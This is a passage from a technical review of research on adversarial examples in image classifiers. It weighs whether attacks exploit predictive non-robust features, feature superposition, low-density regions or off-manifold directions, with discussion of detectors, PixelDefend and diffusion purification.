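With standard training, bugs account for 64.3% of successes at the smallest bound, 1/255, and almost none at 8/255. The 64.3% figure depends heavily on the cut-off, and a stricter one of 0.01 lowers it to 23.1%. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photos, the share also fell as the bound grew, from 34.7% at 3/255 to 1.2% at 16/255.

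Bugs still exist at larger bounds, because every perturbation that fits within 1/255 also fits within 8/255. Nakkiran's search found non-transferring perturbations at 8/255 for nearly every image. Standard gradient descent finds different perturbations when the bound is larger. Crawford and colleagues suggest that predictive patterns shape the loss more strongly during training, so the gradient tends to lead to them.

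A high score doesn't prove that predictive patterns caused the error, either. The attack runs for 100 steps even if it succeeds sooner, so it could fool the network early on by exploiting a quirk, then add predictive patterns that also sway the other four.

Other evidence suggests that the two kinds of perturbation differ. Crawford and colleagues randomly flipped, cropped, slightly rotated and recoloured attacked images, as they had done with the training images. The network still gave the target class for 95.1% of standard attacks. It did so for only 3.9% of attacks built by Nakkiran's method, and returned to the correct class for 85.7% of them. A predictive pattern should survive such changes, because the network was trained to ignore them.

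Sharpness-aware minimisation gives a second reason to separate bugs from predictive patterns. This training method looks for weights at which the loss stays low when the weights change slightly. It raised robust accuracy at 1/255 from 66.5% to 79.1% and removed many of the bugs. But the average size of the smallest perturbation that noticeably shifted the predictive patterns stayed at 0.013 (about 3/255), whereas adversarial training raised it to 0.051 (about 13/255). The method apparently fixes bugs without changing the network's reliance on fragile patterns.

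Crawford and colleagues think the two kinds lie on a continuum, and in their count they assume that networks trained from different starting weights learn much the same patterns. At the bound of 8/255 that most CIFAR-10 studies use, the count supports Ilyas and colleagues, because nearly all successful attacks on a standard network change something that other networks also respond to.

### Non-robust features and training without labels

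Other networks may respond to a pattern only because they trained on the same task. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* tests this by changing the task. Supervised learning trains a network to name the class of a picture. Contrastive learning trains it to give two altered copies of one picture similar internal features and different pictures dissimilar ones, masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden patches, and diffusion trains it to remove added noise. The last three use no labels, so the researchers trained a linear classifier on the features each network had learned and tested it on ordinary images.

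The training pictures came from Ilyas and colleagues' rebuilding procedure, using an adversarially trained network for the "robust" set and a standard network for the "non-robust" set. In the table, 100 would mean the same accuracy as a network trained on the original pictures with the same objective.

| Training pictures | Supervised | Contrastive | Masked patches | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
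| CIFAR-10, robust | 88.0 | 79.1 | 89.6 | 83.1 |
| CIFAR-10, non-robust | 91.4 | 43.3 | 30.7 | 51.2 |
| Tiny ImageNet, robust | 88.0 | 77.5 | 69.1 | 86.1 |
| Tiny ImageNet, non-robust | 64.5 | 7.4 | 13.4 | 14.1 |

For supervised networks on CIFAR-10, the non-robust pictures were at least as good as the robust ones, but for the other objectives they were much worse. The researchers propose calling a feature truly useful only if it helps under every objective, and use the lowest of the four figures as the measure. By that standard, non-robust features on CIFAR-10 score 30.7 and robust ones 79.1. The paper concludes that non-robust features are shortcuts for one kind of training and not "real" features.

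This changes what "useful" means. For Ilyas and colleagues, a feature was useful if it correlated with the label. That correlation exists in the data whether or not a network that fills in missing patches ever learns the feature. Under the new definition, a useful feature helps with several tasks, which is closer to what people mean by a real property of an object. Non-robust features can meet the first definition without meeting the second, so the result doesn't undermine the relabelling experiment, but it does make it harder to argue from that experiment that networks have discovered something about cats that people have missed.

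The comparison also has a flaw. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* limited each change to an ℓ2 length of 0.5 when building the non-robust pictures, but set no limit for the robust ones. The robust features were therefore strong and visible, while the non-robust ones were faint. A network that learns to restore missing or noisy pixels gains little from a faint pattern, whatever that pattern predicts. Part of the gap may come from this difference in strength.

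Networks trained without labels also have fragile patterns of their own. A new contrastive network trained on non-robust features from another contrastive network reached 60.0% accuracy, while a supervised network trained on the same features reached 18.7% and a masked-patch network 10.1%. Attacks were similarly specific to the training objective. Perturbations computed to raise the contrastive loss lowered classification accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 78.5% to 70.3%, whereas a direct attack on the classification loss lowered it to 0.8%. This gap depends partly on how the attack is designed, since an attack that moved the contrastive network's features as far as possible lowered accuracy to 33.2%.

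Training without labels doesn't remove the vulnerability. In *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025) compared seven ImageNet networks trained without labels with one supervised network of the same size. Averaged over a range of attacks, the supervised network lost 55% of its accuracy, and the seven trained without labels lost between 46% and 57%.

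### Small pieces of recognisable patterns

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* hypothesizes that many non-robust features are small parts of what people see, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. The paper calls these features "entangled" with robust ones and distinguishes them from dataset artefacts that merely correlate with a class. If this is right, the word "shortcut" is misleading for entangled features, because it suggests that they have nothing to do with what people see.

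To test this, the researchers trained a classifier on randomly relabelled images, so that only non-robust features could help it. They then tested it on images rebuilt to keep only the features of an adversarially trained network. If the classifier had learned only unrelated artefacts, it should have done no better than guessing, which gives 10% on CIFAR-10 and 11.1% on ImageNet-9, a nine-class subset of ImageNet. It scored between 21.4% and 23.4% on CIFAR-10, depending on how robust the network used for rebuilding was, and between 24.3% and 31.4% on ImageNet-9.

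To rule out leaked robust features, the researchers repeated the test with a fixed relabelling. The CIFAR-10 scores fell to between 11.1% and 14.3%, barely above guessing, while the ImageNet-9 scores stayed between 21.8% and 24.4%. Because relying on visible shapes now led to wrong answers, even a score slightly above guessing is some evidence for entanglement, but the CIFAR-10 evidence is weak.

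The test pictures may also contain non-robust features, since Crawford and colleagues found them in training images rebuilt in the same way. Entanglement would explain that finding, but the rebuilding may also leave in some fragile patterns that don't belong to any recognisable object.

The same experiments suggest that networks share robust features more than fragile ones. A standard CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 58.3% of pictures rebuilt from another standard network's features, and 79.9% when the features came from a network with a little adversarial training (ℓ2, ε = 1/16). One network might recognise dogs by the nose and another by the ear or the fur. The two would then have different weaknesses, even though both were responding to real parts of the animal. A perturbation that fails to transfer might therefore still carry class information, which makes Crawford and colleagues'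 bugs harder to interpret. Their networks all had the same design, so this should matter less for them than for networks of different designs.

### Interference between stored features

Superposition offers a way for a perturbation to fool a network, and even transfer to others, when the perturbation's pattern doesn't predict a class in the data. In this literature, a feature is a direction in the space of a network's internal activations that the network uses to record one property of an image. A layer of d numbers has room for only d directions at right angles to one another, but a network can store more features than that if their directions overlap. Researchers call this superposition. ResNet-18, for instance, computes its scores for 1,000 ImageNet classes from 512 numbers. The overlap usually does little harm, because any one image contains few of the features.

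Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write the internal state as h = Σ aᵢvᵢ, where aᵢ is the amount of feature i in the image and vᵢ is its direction, a vector of length 1. The network reads feature j by projecting h onto vⱼ:

vⱼ·h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vⱼ·vᵢ), summed over all i other than j.

The first term is the feature itself and the rest is interference. Suppose a network stores three features, A, B and C, as directions in a plane, 120° apart. The dot product of any two directions is then cos 120° = −0.5. An image with one unit of A and nothing else gives readouts of 1 for A and −0.5 for each of B and C. Lowering A by 0.2 changes the readout of C by (−0.2)(−0.5) = +0.1, although the image still contains no C.

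This is enough to trigger a detector that reports C when its readout exceeds some threshold. It can't fool a classifier that picks the largest readout, because the interference is even. The readout of A minus the readout of C always equals 1.5 times the true difference between A and C, so their order never changes.

Uneven overlaps between features can change the classifier's answer. Suppose four features, A, B, C and D, point at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°. An image with 0.5 of A and 0.4 of B gives readouts of 0.5 and 0.4, and the classifier correctly answers A. Adding 0.15 of C, which points directly away from A, lowers the readout of A to 0.35. The readout of B stays at 0.4, so the classifier now answers B, even though the image still contains more A than B and the perturbation carries no evidence for B.

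### Do the experiments show that superposition is a cause?

Stevinson and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial task in which the right answer is always known. Each input contains some evidence for every class, and the correct class is the one with the most. They trained small linear networks that compressed the classes into fewer dimensions, then attacked the networks using projected gradient descent. The geometry predicts the best perturbation exactly, and the perturbations the attack found matched it closely, with cosine similarities between 0.92 and 0.97, compared with about 0 for random directions.

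They then gave the network as many dimensions as classes, which let it store every class at right angles to the others. At every bound they tried, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. With the number of dimensions fixed, adding classes steadily lowered robust accuracy. When they kept one class at right angles to all the rest, attacks between the other classes did not change the evidence for that class.

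In the artificial task, these interventions show that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability. With extra dimensions, the network can compare the evidence exactly, so any change that alters its answer also alters the right answer. Its complete success is less impressive than it looks, because no photograph classifier can make such an exact comparison.

The experiments also suggest why attacks transfer between networks. When the input features occurred independently, networks trained from different starting weights arranged them differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When the features tended to occur together in a fixed cyclic order, the networks arranged them in nearly the same way, and 98% transferred. Two networks can therefore share a weakness because the data led both to the same overlaps, even if the perturbation contains no evidence for the wrong class. Under Crawford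 and colleagues' score, such a perturbation would count as using predictive patterns.

For photographs the evidence is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, with a narrow layer just before the output. They checked whether the overlaps between class directions predicted how an attack would change the scores of classes other than the original and the target. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten, so the overlaps explain little of the pattern when there are as many dimensions as classes. Much of the correlation would appear whether or not the overlaps made the attack easier, because an attack that moves the internal state from one class direction towards another must also change the score of every class that overlaps with that movement. Stevinson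 and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, go further and suggest that superposition might be the main cause. They trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then restore them. These networks had no classes to confuse, so "vulnerability" meant a larger error in the restored features. When the features were made rarer, the networks stored more of them, and vulnerability generally rose with the number stored. It dipped where the network arranged features in opposite pairs, so the arrangement matters too. Conversely, adversarial training reduced superposition.

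Gorton and Lewis could not change superposition directly in a real ResNet-18, so they compared standard and adversarially trained versions using sparse autoencoders, which are trained to rebuild a network's activations from a few features at a time. The autoencoders reconstructed activations better in the more robust networks, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. They also found that projected gradient descent made 2.8 times as many of these features active in the last stage of the standard network, as one would expect if attacks exploit many small overlaps between features.

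Neither finding shows that superposition makes a real classifier fragile. The first shows that changing robustness affects superposition, which is the reverse of the effect in question. That result also fits the account of Ilyas and colleagues, because a network that had stopped using fragile patterns would have fewer features to rebuild.

Interference alone also doesn't explain the relabelling experiment well. In the four-direction example, a new network trained on the attacked images, labelled B, would learn that a little C indicates B. This is false of ordinary images, so the network would do badly on them. But networks trained on standard perturbations after fixed relabelling did far better than guessing. Gorton and Lewis suggest that perturbations encode interfering combinations of features that are useful in themselves, but they did not test this by training a new network on such perturbations.

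## Are adversarial images improbable images?

According to claim B, an attack works by moving the image to a region where natural images are rare. Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, describe adversarial images as a special type of out-of-distribution input, or input unlike the training data. They make an exception for perturbed images that are still natural but that the classifier gets wrong. Researchers can't directly measure the density of natural images, p(x), so they have to estimate it to test the claim.

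### How to estimate the probability of an image

PixelCNN, the generative model behind PixelDefend, multiplies together the probabilities of an image's colour values. The product is extremely small, so researchers report bits per dimension:

BPD(x) = −log₂ p(x) / D,

where D is the number of coordinates. A higher figure means a less probable image. A model that always gave all 256 possible colour values equal probability would score 8, and the PixelCNN that Song and colleagues trained averaged about 3.0 on CIFAR-10 test images. Small differences matter here, since a rise of only 0.1 makes a 32×32 image about 10⁹² times less probable.

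A diffusion model learns to remove Gaussian noise from images, which also gives information about the density. If y is an image with added noise of standard deviation σ, the best estimate of the clean image x is

E[x | y] = y + σ²∇log p_σ(y),

where p_σ is the density of noisy images. The correction that the model makes to a noisy image, divided by σ², is therefore the gradient of the log-density. Researchers call this gradient the score, and it points towards more probable images. An actual log-likelihood takes more work, because a program has to follow the image step by step to pure noise and add up the changes in density along the way. According to *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (2024), the second derivatives needed for this cost roughly twice as much to compute as the score. Many studies use the length of the score or the size of the correction instead.

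### PixelDefend

Song and colleagues trained PixelCNN on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and then attacked a ResNet that classified 92% of test images correctly. At a bound of 8/255, the attacked images had systematically lower likelihoods than the originals, although PixelCNN had no information about the attacks or the ResNet. To test a single image, they compared its probability with those of the training images:

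p = (T + 1)/(N + 1),

where N is the number of training images and T is the number that are no more probable than the new one. If 499 out of 50,000 training images are that improbable, p is 0.01. For images from the training distribution, these p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and those of clean test images nearly were. The p-values of attacked images were not, especially for the one-step attack and the basic iterative method. The effect was weaker for DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which look for the smallest perturbation that works.

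PixelDefend then tries to repair the image by replacing each colour value, in order, with the value within 16 steps of the received one to which PixelCNN assigns the highest probability. An unmodified classifier labels the result. The table gives the ResNet's accuracy on CIFAR-10, in percent, at a bound of 8/255.

| | Unaltered | Random noise | One-step attack | Basic iterative method | DeepFool | Carlini–Wagner |
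|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet alone | 92 | 87 | 15 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| ResNet after purification | 85 | 83 | 46 | 46 | 80 | 78 |

These attackers did not take the purifier into account. Song and colleagues also tried to attack the purifier and classifier together, but the gradients vanished in the long chain of computations. Ten hours of computing produced 100 images, none of which fooled the system. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) later reduced the accuracy of an ordinary classifier behind PixelDefend to 9% at about the same bound. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained classifier gave no extra robustness.

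### Random noise is improbable too

In an appendix, Song and colleagues report a result that is stronger evidence against claim B than the broken defence is. Of 10,000 clean test images, 175 had more than 4.5 bits per dimension. After they added random noise within the same bound of 8/255, 9,874 did. So nearly all the noisy images were in a low-probability region, yet the ResNet still classified 87.3% of them correctly. Purification slightly lowered accuracy on these images, though it helped when the noise was twice as strong.

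Song and colleagues reply that a classifier can fit the data without withstanding random noise. They describe a modified ResNet that gives a random label to any image with at least 4.5 bits per dimension. It would score about 90.6% on clean images and 11.0% on noisy ones, so a classifier can do well on the test set and still fail almost everywhere else. They attribute the real ResNet's resistance to a bias that many networks share. This is a fair reply, but in making it they concede that improbability only makes errors possible. Something else has to explain why real networks make errors after one improbable change but not another.

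A simple model shows the same thing. Suppose that natural images vary with a standard deviation of 0.1 in every direction that leads off the data manifold. A perturbation that uses the full 8/255 on a 32×32 image has a length of 1.7. If it points entirely in those directions and starts from the middle of the distribution, it lowers the log-density by

1.7² / (2 × 0.1²) ≈ 145,

which makes the image about 10⁶³ times less probable. This cost depends only on the length of the shift, so it is the same whether or not the shift fools the classifier.

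Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, measured how much a perturbation's direction matters when its length is fixed. For each of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, they mixed an adversarial perturbation with random ones in varying proportions and rescaled every mixture to the same length. As the adversarial share grew, accuracy stayed high at first and then dropped abruptly. At the average steepness, it fell from 75% to 25% while the weight on the adversarial direction rose by only about 0.11. Liu and Wei conclude that the misclassified images around a photograph form fairly large, continuous regions, whereas Szegedy and colleagues had imagined something more like small, scattered pockets.

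An improbable image can also fool an optimal classifier. In the example of two Gaussian clouds, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.02 along the two coordinates, a step of length 0.12 brought a typical point to the decision boundary. That step also lowers the log-density by about 16, so the point ends up where data almost never occur. But the classifier uses the best possible rule everywhere, including there, so more training examples would not help. Its answer changes because the low-variance second coordinate is strong evidence about the class, as in claim A.

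### High likelihood for unfamiliar images

Claim B also assumes that low density goes with a lack of training examples. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that this assumption can fail badly for generative models. They trained one such model, Glow, on CIFAR-10, which contains animals and vehicles, and tested it on house numbers from SVHN. The CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.46 bits per dimension and the house numbers 2.39, which means that the house numbers were far more probable under the model. PixelCNN and a variational autoencoder showed the same pattern. This is a problem for Song and colleagues, who had used photographs of house numbers as their example of images that a classifier was not trained for.

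Nalisnick and colleagues attribute the effect partly to the variance of the data. Suppose that 3,072 coordinates vary independently around a mean, each with the same Gaussian spread. A typical image then has a log-density about 1,536 below that of the mean image, because each coordinate lowers it by half a unit on average. The mean image has the highest density, even though a random draw will almost never come close to it. For the same reason, a set of images that varies less than the training set can have a higher density.

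Better generative models have not removed the problem. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) scored images by the loss of a diffusion model trained on ImageNet. This score picked out unfamiliar images from iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs, fairly well, but failed badly on pictures of textures. Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, attribute such failures to computing likelihood on pixels. When they applied a diffusion model's likelihood to the features of a pre-trained network instead, it performed about as well as the best detectors. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, show that likelihood is the best possible detector if the unfamiliar data are spread uniformly.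 Adversarial images do not meet this condition, since each lies very close to a natural image.

There is still little reason to doubt that noise makes a particular photograph less probable, because comparing a photograph with its own noisy copy is easier than comparing a photograph of a dog with one of a house number. But low density is weak evidence that an image is unfamiliar to the classifier. The generative model assigns high density to images of house numbers, even though a CIFAR-10 classifier was never trained on them.

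### Density in a network's features

Other detectors measure density among a classifier's internal features. Kernel density estimation asks how close the features f(x) are to those of the training images xᵢ, usually with a formula such as

K(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ exp(−‖f(x) − f(xᵢ)‖²/h²),

where h determines how quickly a training image stops counting as a neighbour. The Mahalanobis detector fits a Gaussian cloud to the features of each class and measures the distance to its centre, giving more weight to directions in which the features vary little. Local intrinsic dimensionality measures how fast the number of neighbours grows with distance. If doubling the radius gives eight times as many neighbours, the local dimension is 3. The last two methods are still in use as baselines, for example in *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* (2026).

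Yang and colleagues applied all three to whole images and to R(x), the part of an image that their class-disentanglement method marks as class-relevant. The table gives the area under the ROC curve, in percent. This is the chance that a detector rates a random attacked image as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing gives 50. Each cell lists the score for whole images, then the score for R(x). Projected gradient descent used an ℓ∞ bound.

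| | CIFAR-10, one-step attack | CIFAR-10, projected gradient descent | Restricted ImageNet, one-step attack | Restricted ImageNet, projected gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | 85.7 / 89.7 | 94.6 / 99.3 | 70.3 / 99.6 | 99.8 / 100.0 |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | 93.6 / 98.6 | 93.2 / 97.6 | 85.9 / 99.9 | 99.5 / 99.7 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 98.7 / 99.4 | 95.4 / 99.8 | 85.0 / 100.0 | 99.7 / 100.0 |

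Every detector did better on R(x), as one would expect if the perturbation is concentrated there. But Yang and colleagues also changed the network. For R(x), they attacked a classifier trained on remainders and used its features, whereas for whole images they used an ordinary classifier. So some of the improvement may come from using a network whose features react more strongly to attacks.

The scores for whole images fit the earlier point that an image with unusual features need not be improbable. The one-step attack changes almost every colour value by the maximum allowed amount, and PixelCNN detected it easily. On Restricted ImageNet, kernel density detected the one-step attack much less reliably than it detected projected gradient descent. An attack succeeds by changing the features, and a stronger attack probably pushes them further from their usual values. Unusual features may therefore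 simply result from the attack's success.

A detector can also work well without estimating density well. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* gradually replaced the measured covariance in the Mahalanobis detector's Gaussian model with a trivial one. As the model's fit to ordinary test images worsened, it became steadily better at detecting unfamiliar ones.

### Detectors and informed attackers

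Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, re-tested ten detectors, including one based on kernel density, from seven papers. Six were significantly less effective than believed even when the attacker ignored the detector. An attacker who took the detector into account could evade all ten. Evading them sometimes required slightly larger perturbations on handwritten digits, but the CIFAR-10 images still looked the same as the originals. Carlini and Wagner concluded that adversarial images do not inherently have the properties people had thought were intrinsic to them.

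This rules out an easy argument for claim B. A detector may show that one attack's images are unusual by one measure, but the re-test produced other images, also very close to the originals, that fool the classifier and look ordinary by the same measure. So a detector's success cannot establish that *all* adversarial images are improbable. The re-test doesn't establish the opposite, because an image that looks probable under a flawed estimate of density might still be improbable under the true one.

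PixelDefend came out a few months later and was not among the ten. But Song and colleagues noticed that PixelCNN easily detects changes that lower an image's probability and has more trouble with changes that raise it. Malinin and Gales tried to make evasion harder by training a network to be confident about familiar images and uncertain about unfamiliar ones. An attacker then has to change the network's answer without raising its uncertainty. In 2018 they found this very difficult but still possible in some cases.

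### Recent measurements with diffusion models

Diffusion models have provided some new support for the first half of claim B, that the perturbation moves the image somewhere less probable. In *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured the length of the score for a batch of attacked CIFAR-10 images, taking a longer score as a sign that an image is further from clean data. The length rose consistently as they increased the bound on the perturbation from 0 to 8/255.

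For a Gaussian, the score has length r/σ² at a distance r from the centre. If σ is 0.1, a shift of 1.7 from the centre gives a score of length 170, again whether the shift is random or adversarial. The experiment varied only the strength of the attack, so it shows that larger perturbations move images further from clean data, but not that this movement causes the errors.

Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues (2026) use a related measure in *PurSAMERE*. They add a little noise to an image x, remove it with a diffusion-type model, and compute the average squared distance between the result and x, divided by σ². Among images close together in pixel space, this error is typically larger for adversarial ones. Their defence searches near the received image for one with a smaller error. They prove that, under some further assumptions, this search leads to a local peak of the density as the noise shrinks.

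### What successful purification proves

Diffusion purification adds Gaussian noise to an image and then uses a diffusion model to remove it, which is meant to remove the perturbation too. The amount of noise matters a lot. In one of Sun and colleagues' examples, the classifier labeled the purified image "frog" when the usual amount was added, but correctly labeled it "dog" when less was added. The two purified images can look the same to a person.

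Even if purification restores the right answer, that does not show that the attack worked by pushing the image away from natural ones. Liu and Wei found on CIFAR-10 that purification left attacked images further from the originals, so it was not undoing the perturbation. With a standard diffusion model, the average ℓ2 distance from the original rose from 1.08 to 3.64, and a measure of visual similarity fell from 0.97 to 0.80. The same happened with random noise. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) also finds that purifiers rarely reverse a perturbation, and more often smooth it or redirect it.

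Purification might instead make attacked images more like natural ones as a group, without restoring each original. The Fréchet Inception Distance between attacked and clean images fell after purification, but a lower distance didn't reliably correspond to higher robust accuracy across methods and amounts of noise.

Much of the apparent robustness came from randomness. The defence adds different noise every time, so an attacker computes a perturbation against one set of random numbers and the defence uses another. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, gave the attacker the random numbers that the defence would use, and the defence lost most of its robustness. In Liu and Wei's version of this test, robust accuracy fell from 71.9% to 23.7% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and from 63.7% to 29.5% on ImageNet at 4/255.

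Liu and Wei attribute the remaining robustness to compression. With the random numbers fixed, purification moves nearby images closer together, shrinking the difference between an image and its perturbed copy to about a quarter of its original size. Attacking the purified classifier is therefore roughly like attacking the undefended one with perturbations a quarter as large. From this shrinkage and the size of the perturbations needed to fool the undefended classifier, they predicted robust accuracies of 26.0%, 40.9% and 10.6% for three ways of running the diffusion model. The measured values were 23.7%, 34.9% and 10.9%.

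Density partly determines how much purification shrinks the differences between images. Suppose natural images follow a Gaussian distribution with variance v in some direction. One small step of size h up the gradient of the log-density then multiplies differences in that direction by 1 − h/v. With h = 0.005, a difference shrinks by half where v is 0.01 and by only 0.5% where v is 1. Purification therefore mostly removes changes in directions where natural images hardly vary. It succeeds against attacks computed on the undefended classifier, which is reasonable evidence that those perturbations lie largely in such directions.

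But shrinking a perturbation helps no matter why the perturbation fools the classifier. In the two-cloud example, purification would suppress the quiet coordinate, which holds the fragile evidence about the class. So a successful repair is compatible with claim A, with claim B, or with an overfitted boundary that runs close to the image.

The failures are harder to explain under claim B. When the attacker knew the random numbers, the classifier was right on only 23.7% of the attacked images after purification, compared with 85.8% of purified clean images. All of these images had been through purification, which moves images towards higher density. Some may still have been improbable in ways the diffusion model missed, but moving them towards natural images was not enough to make the classifier reliable.

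## Must a perturbation leave the manifold of natural images?

Claim B also has a purely geometric version, in which an attacker succeeds by moving an image slightly off the data manifold.

Suppose every image in one class has u = +1 and every image in the other has u = −1, where u is a single coordinate. In k other coordinates, v₁ to v_k, all images have the value 0. The data manifold then lies along u, and the v coordinates lead off it. A linear classifier computes

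au + b(v₁ + … + v_k)

and chooses the first class if the result is positive. On the data the second term is always zero, so b has no effect on accuracy. But the distance from each image to the decision boundary is

a/√(a² + kb²).

With a = 1 and b = 0, the distance is 1. With b = 0.1 and k = 10,000, it is about 0.1. The shortest successful perturbation changes each v coordinate by about 0.001 and lowers u only from 1 to 0.99. A random perturbation of the same length would typically change the score by only 0.01. An attacker who had to stay on the manifold would still need a step of length 1. More training images of the same kind would not reveal the weakness. A person who looked only at u would never be fooled.

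The example assumes the weight b, although nothing in the data requires it. A geometric explanation has to include a reason why training would produce such a weight.

### Tilted boundaries

Tanay and Griffin proposed in 2016 that overfitting produces this tilt. They compared linear classifiers with the nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns an image to the class whose average image is closer. The angle between a linear classifier's weights and the nearest-centroid classifier's weights measures how far the boundary has tilted. If the boundary passes midway between the two average images, the distance from each average to the boundary is proportional to the cosine of this angle. In the example above, the tilt is 84°, and its cosine is 0.1.

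A boundary can tilt a long way without losing much accuracy if the images hardly vary in the direction of the tilt. For Gaussian data, tilting from angle θ₁ to θ₂ changes the classifier's answer on a share

(1/π)[arctan(r tan θ₂) − arctan(r tan θ₁)]

of the images, where r is the standard deviation in the direction of the tilt divided by the standard deviation across the original boundary. If r is 0.001, tilting from 9° to 81° changes only 0.2% of the answers.

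They then trained support vector machines, linear classifiers that leave a wide margin between classes, to separate handwritten 3s from 7s. The boundary tilted by about 4° under strong regularisation, which penalises large weights, and by 83° under weak regularisation. Test accuracy was best at an intermediate level. As regularisation weakened beyond that level, the classifier overfitted, the boundary tilted into directions where the digits varied little, and the perturbations looked increasingly like fine-grained noise. So an overfitted linear classifier can have adversarial images like those of a deep network.

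Rescaling the data can have an even stronger effect. When Tanay and Griffin stretched the data until the digits varied equally in every direction, rounding errors became large enough to affect the classifier. Its test error was only 1.5%, but a perturbation of length around 10⁻¹⁸ could change its answer.

Overfitting does not explain the weight b in the example, though. The support vector machines never tilted into directions where the digits did not vary, because such directions cannot help fit the training labels. Tanay and Griffin offered the extension to deep networks only as a hypothesis.

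### Weights left over from the start of training

Training a linear classifier adjusts each weight in proportion to the corresponding coordinate. In the example, every v coordinate is 0, so training never changes b. If b starts at 0.1, it stays there.

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, proved that something similar happens in a simple neural network. Their images lie in a flat subspace, and training adjusts only the network's first layer. The parts of the weights that point out of the subspace keep their random starting values. If D is the number of coordinates, ℓ the number of directions leading out of the subspace, and q the share of neurons active for an image, then the slope of the network's output in those directions is very likely to be at least

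√(qℓ/2D).

With half the neurons active and 99% of directions leading out, the output can change by about 0.5 per unit of distance.

They also proved that a successful perturbation exists, since a steep slope at one point does not guarantee that an attack will succeed. A single direction works for every image in the subspace, and only the necessary length varies. The proof requires far more outward directions than neurons, which limits the network to about eight neurons for a 32×32 colour image. They describe this as a limitation of the proof technique.

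Their experiments went beyond that limit, using three-layer networks trained on MNIST digits that had first been projected onto 32 dimensions, so that the data lay in a subspace. Smaller starting weights in the first layer made the networks harder to fool with unrestricted attacks and with attacks leading out of the subspace, but made almost no difference to attacks within it. Lowering b from 0.1 to 0.01 in the worked example has a similar effect, raising the distance to the boundary from 0.1 to 0.71. The experiments are good evidence that weights left over from initialization cause some of the vulnerability when the data lie exactly in a subspace.

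Shrinking all weights a little at each training step, a common form of regularisation, also removes the leftover part of the weights, because nothing in the data restores it. Many practical networks are trained this way, so the leftover part may contribute less to their vulnerability.

### The gap between intrinsic and ambient dimension

Haldar, Xing and Song (2024) raise another objection in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*. With the usual loss, the weights that separate the classes keep growing if training continues, while the leftover weights stay the same size. The leftover weights eventually become negligible by comparison, and the vulnerability that Melamed and colleagues describe disappears.

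Their own theory gives training a reason to use the extra directions. The data form clusters, each belonging to one class. The intrinsic dimension d is the number of directions needed to describe the signal within the clusters, and the ambient dimension D is the number of coordinates. Each cluster also has a small random offset outside the signal's subspace. For a two-layer network trained to convergence, they prove that the network very probably classifies new images from these clusters correctly, and that perturbations along the offsets can still fool it. The ℓ∞ size of a successful perturbation is at most of order

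d√(log g)/(gτ),

where g = D − d is the dimension gap and τ is the typical offset in one coordinate. As the gap grows, this size falls towards zero. The ℓ2 length levels off instead.

In this theory, all images in a cluster, including new ones, share an offset, so the offset helps to predict the label. The perturbation adds the offsets typical of one class and subtracts those typical of the other. The offsets are therefore useful, non-robust features as Ilyas and colleagues define them, so the theory supports claim A at least as much as claim B.

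The theory also explains little about what people can perceive. Haldar and colleagues tested no human observers; they represent a person by an ideal decision boundary and assume that off-manifold changes need not cross it. The ℓ∞ size shrinks partly because a perturbation of fixed length changes each coordinate less when there are more coordinates. In their simulations, the ℓ∞ size of on-manifold attacks also fell towards zero. They attribute this to how they generated the subspace, but real images can also vary along directions that involve every pixel, such as brightness.

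Their clearest experiment on images added a uniform grey border to MNIST digits. The border adds coordinates without changing the distance between any two digits, much as the worked example adds v coordinates. As the border widened, the ℓ2 length of the perturbation needed to fool a convolutional network fell, then levelled off.

They also trained networks to distinguish dogs from churches at 64, 128 and 320 pixels per side. The networks reached 99% accuracy, but those trained at higher resolution were easier to fool within the same ℓ∞ bound. Estimates of the intrinsic dimension barely changed with resolution. This fits the theory, but resolution also affects how much fine detail a network can use and how much of the picture each filter covers. Tanay and Griffin had found that enlarging images of digits did not make a linear classifier easier to fool, so extra pixels do not always have this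 effect.

### Do extra dimensions make errors inevitable?

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, describe the same gap in terms of codimension, the number of dimensions of the space minus the number of dimensions of the manifold. To resist every perturbation up to length ε, a classifier must be right everywhere in a tube of radius ε around the manifold. This tube has as many dimensions as pixel space, even if the manifold has fewer.

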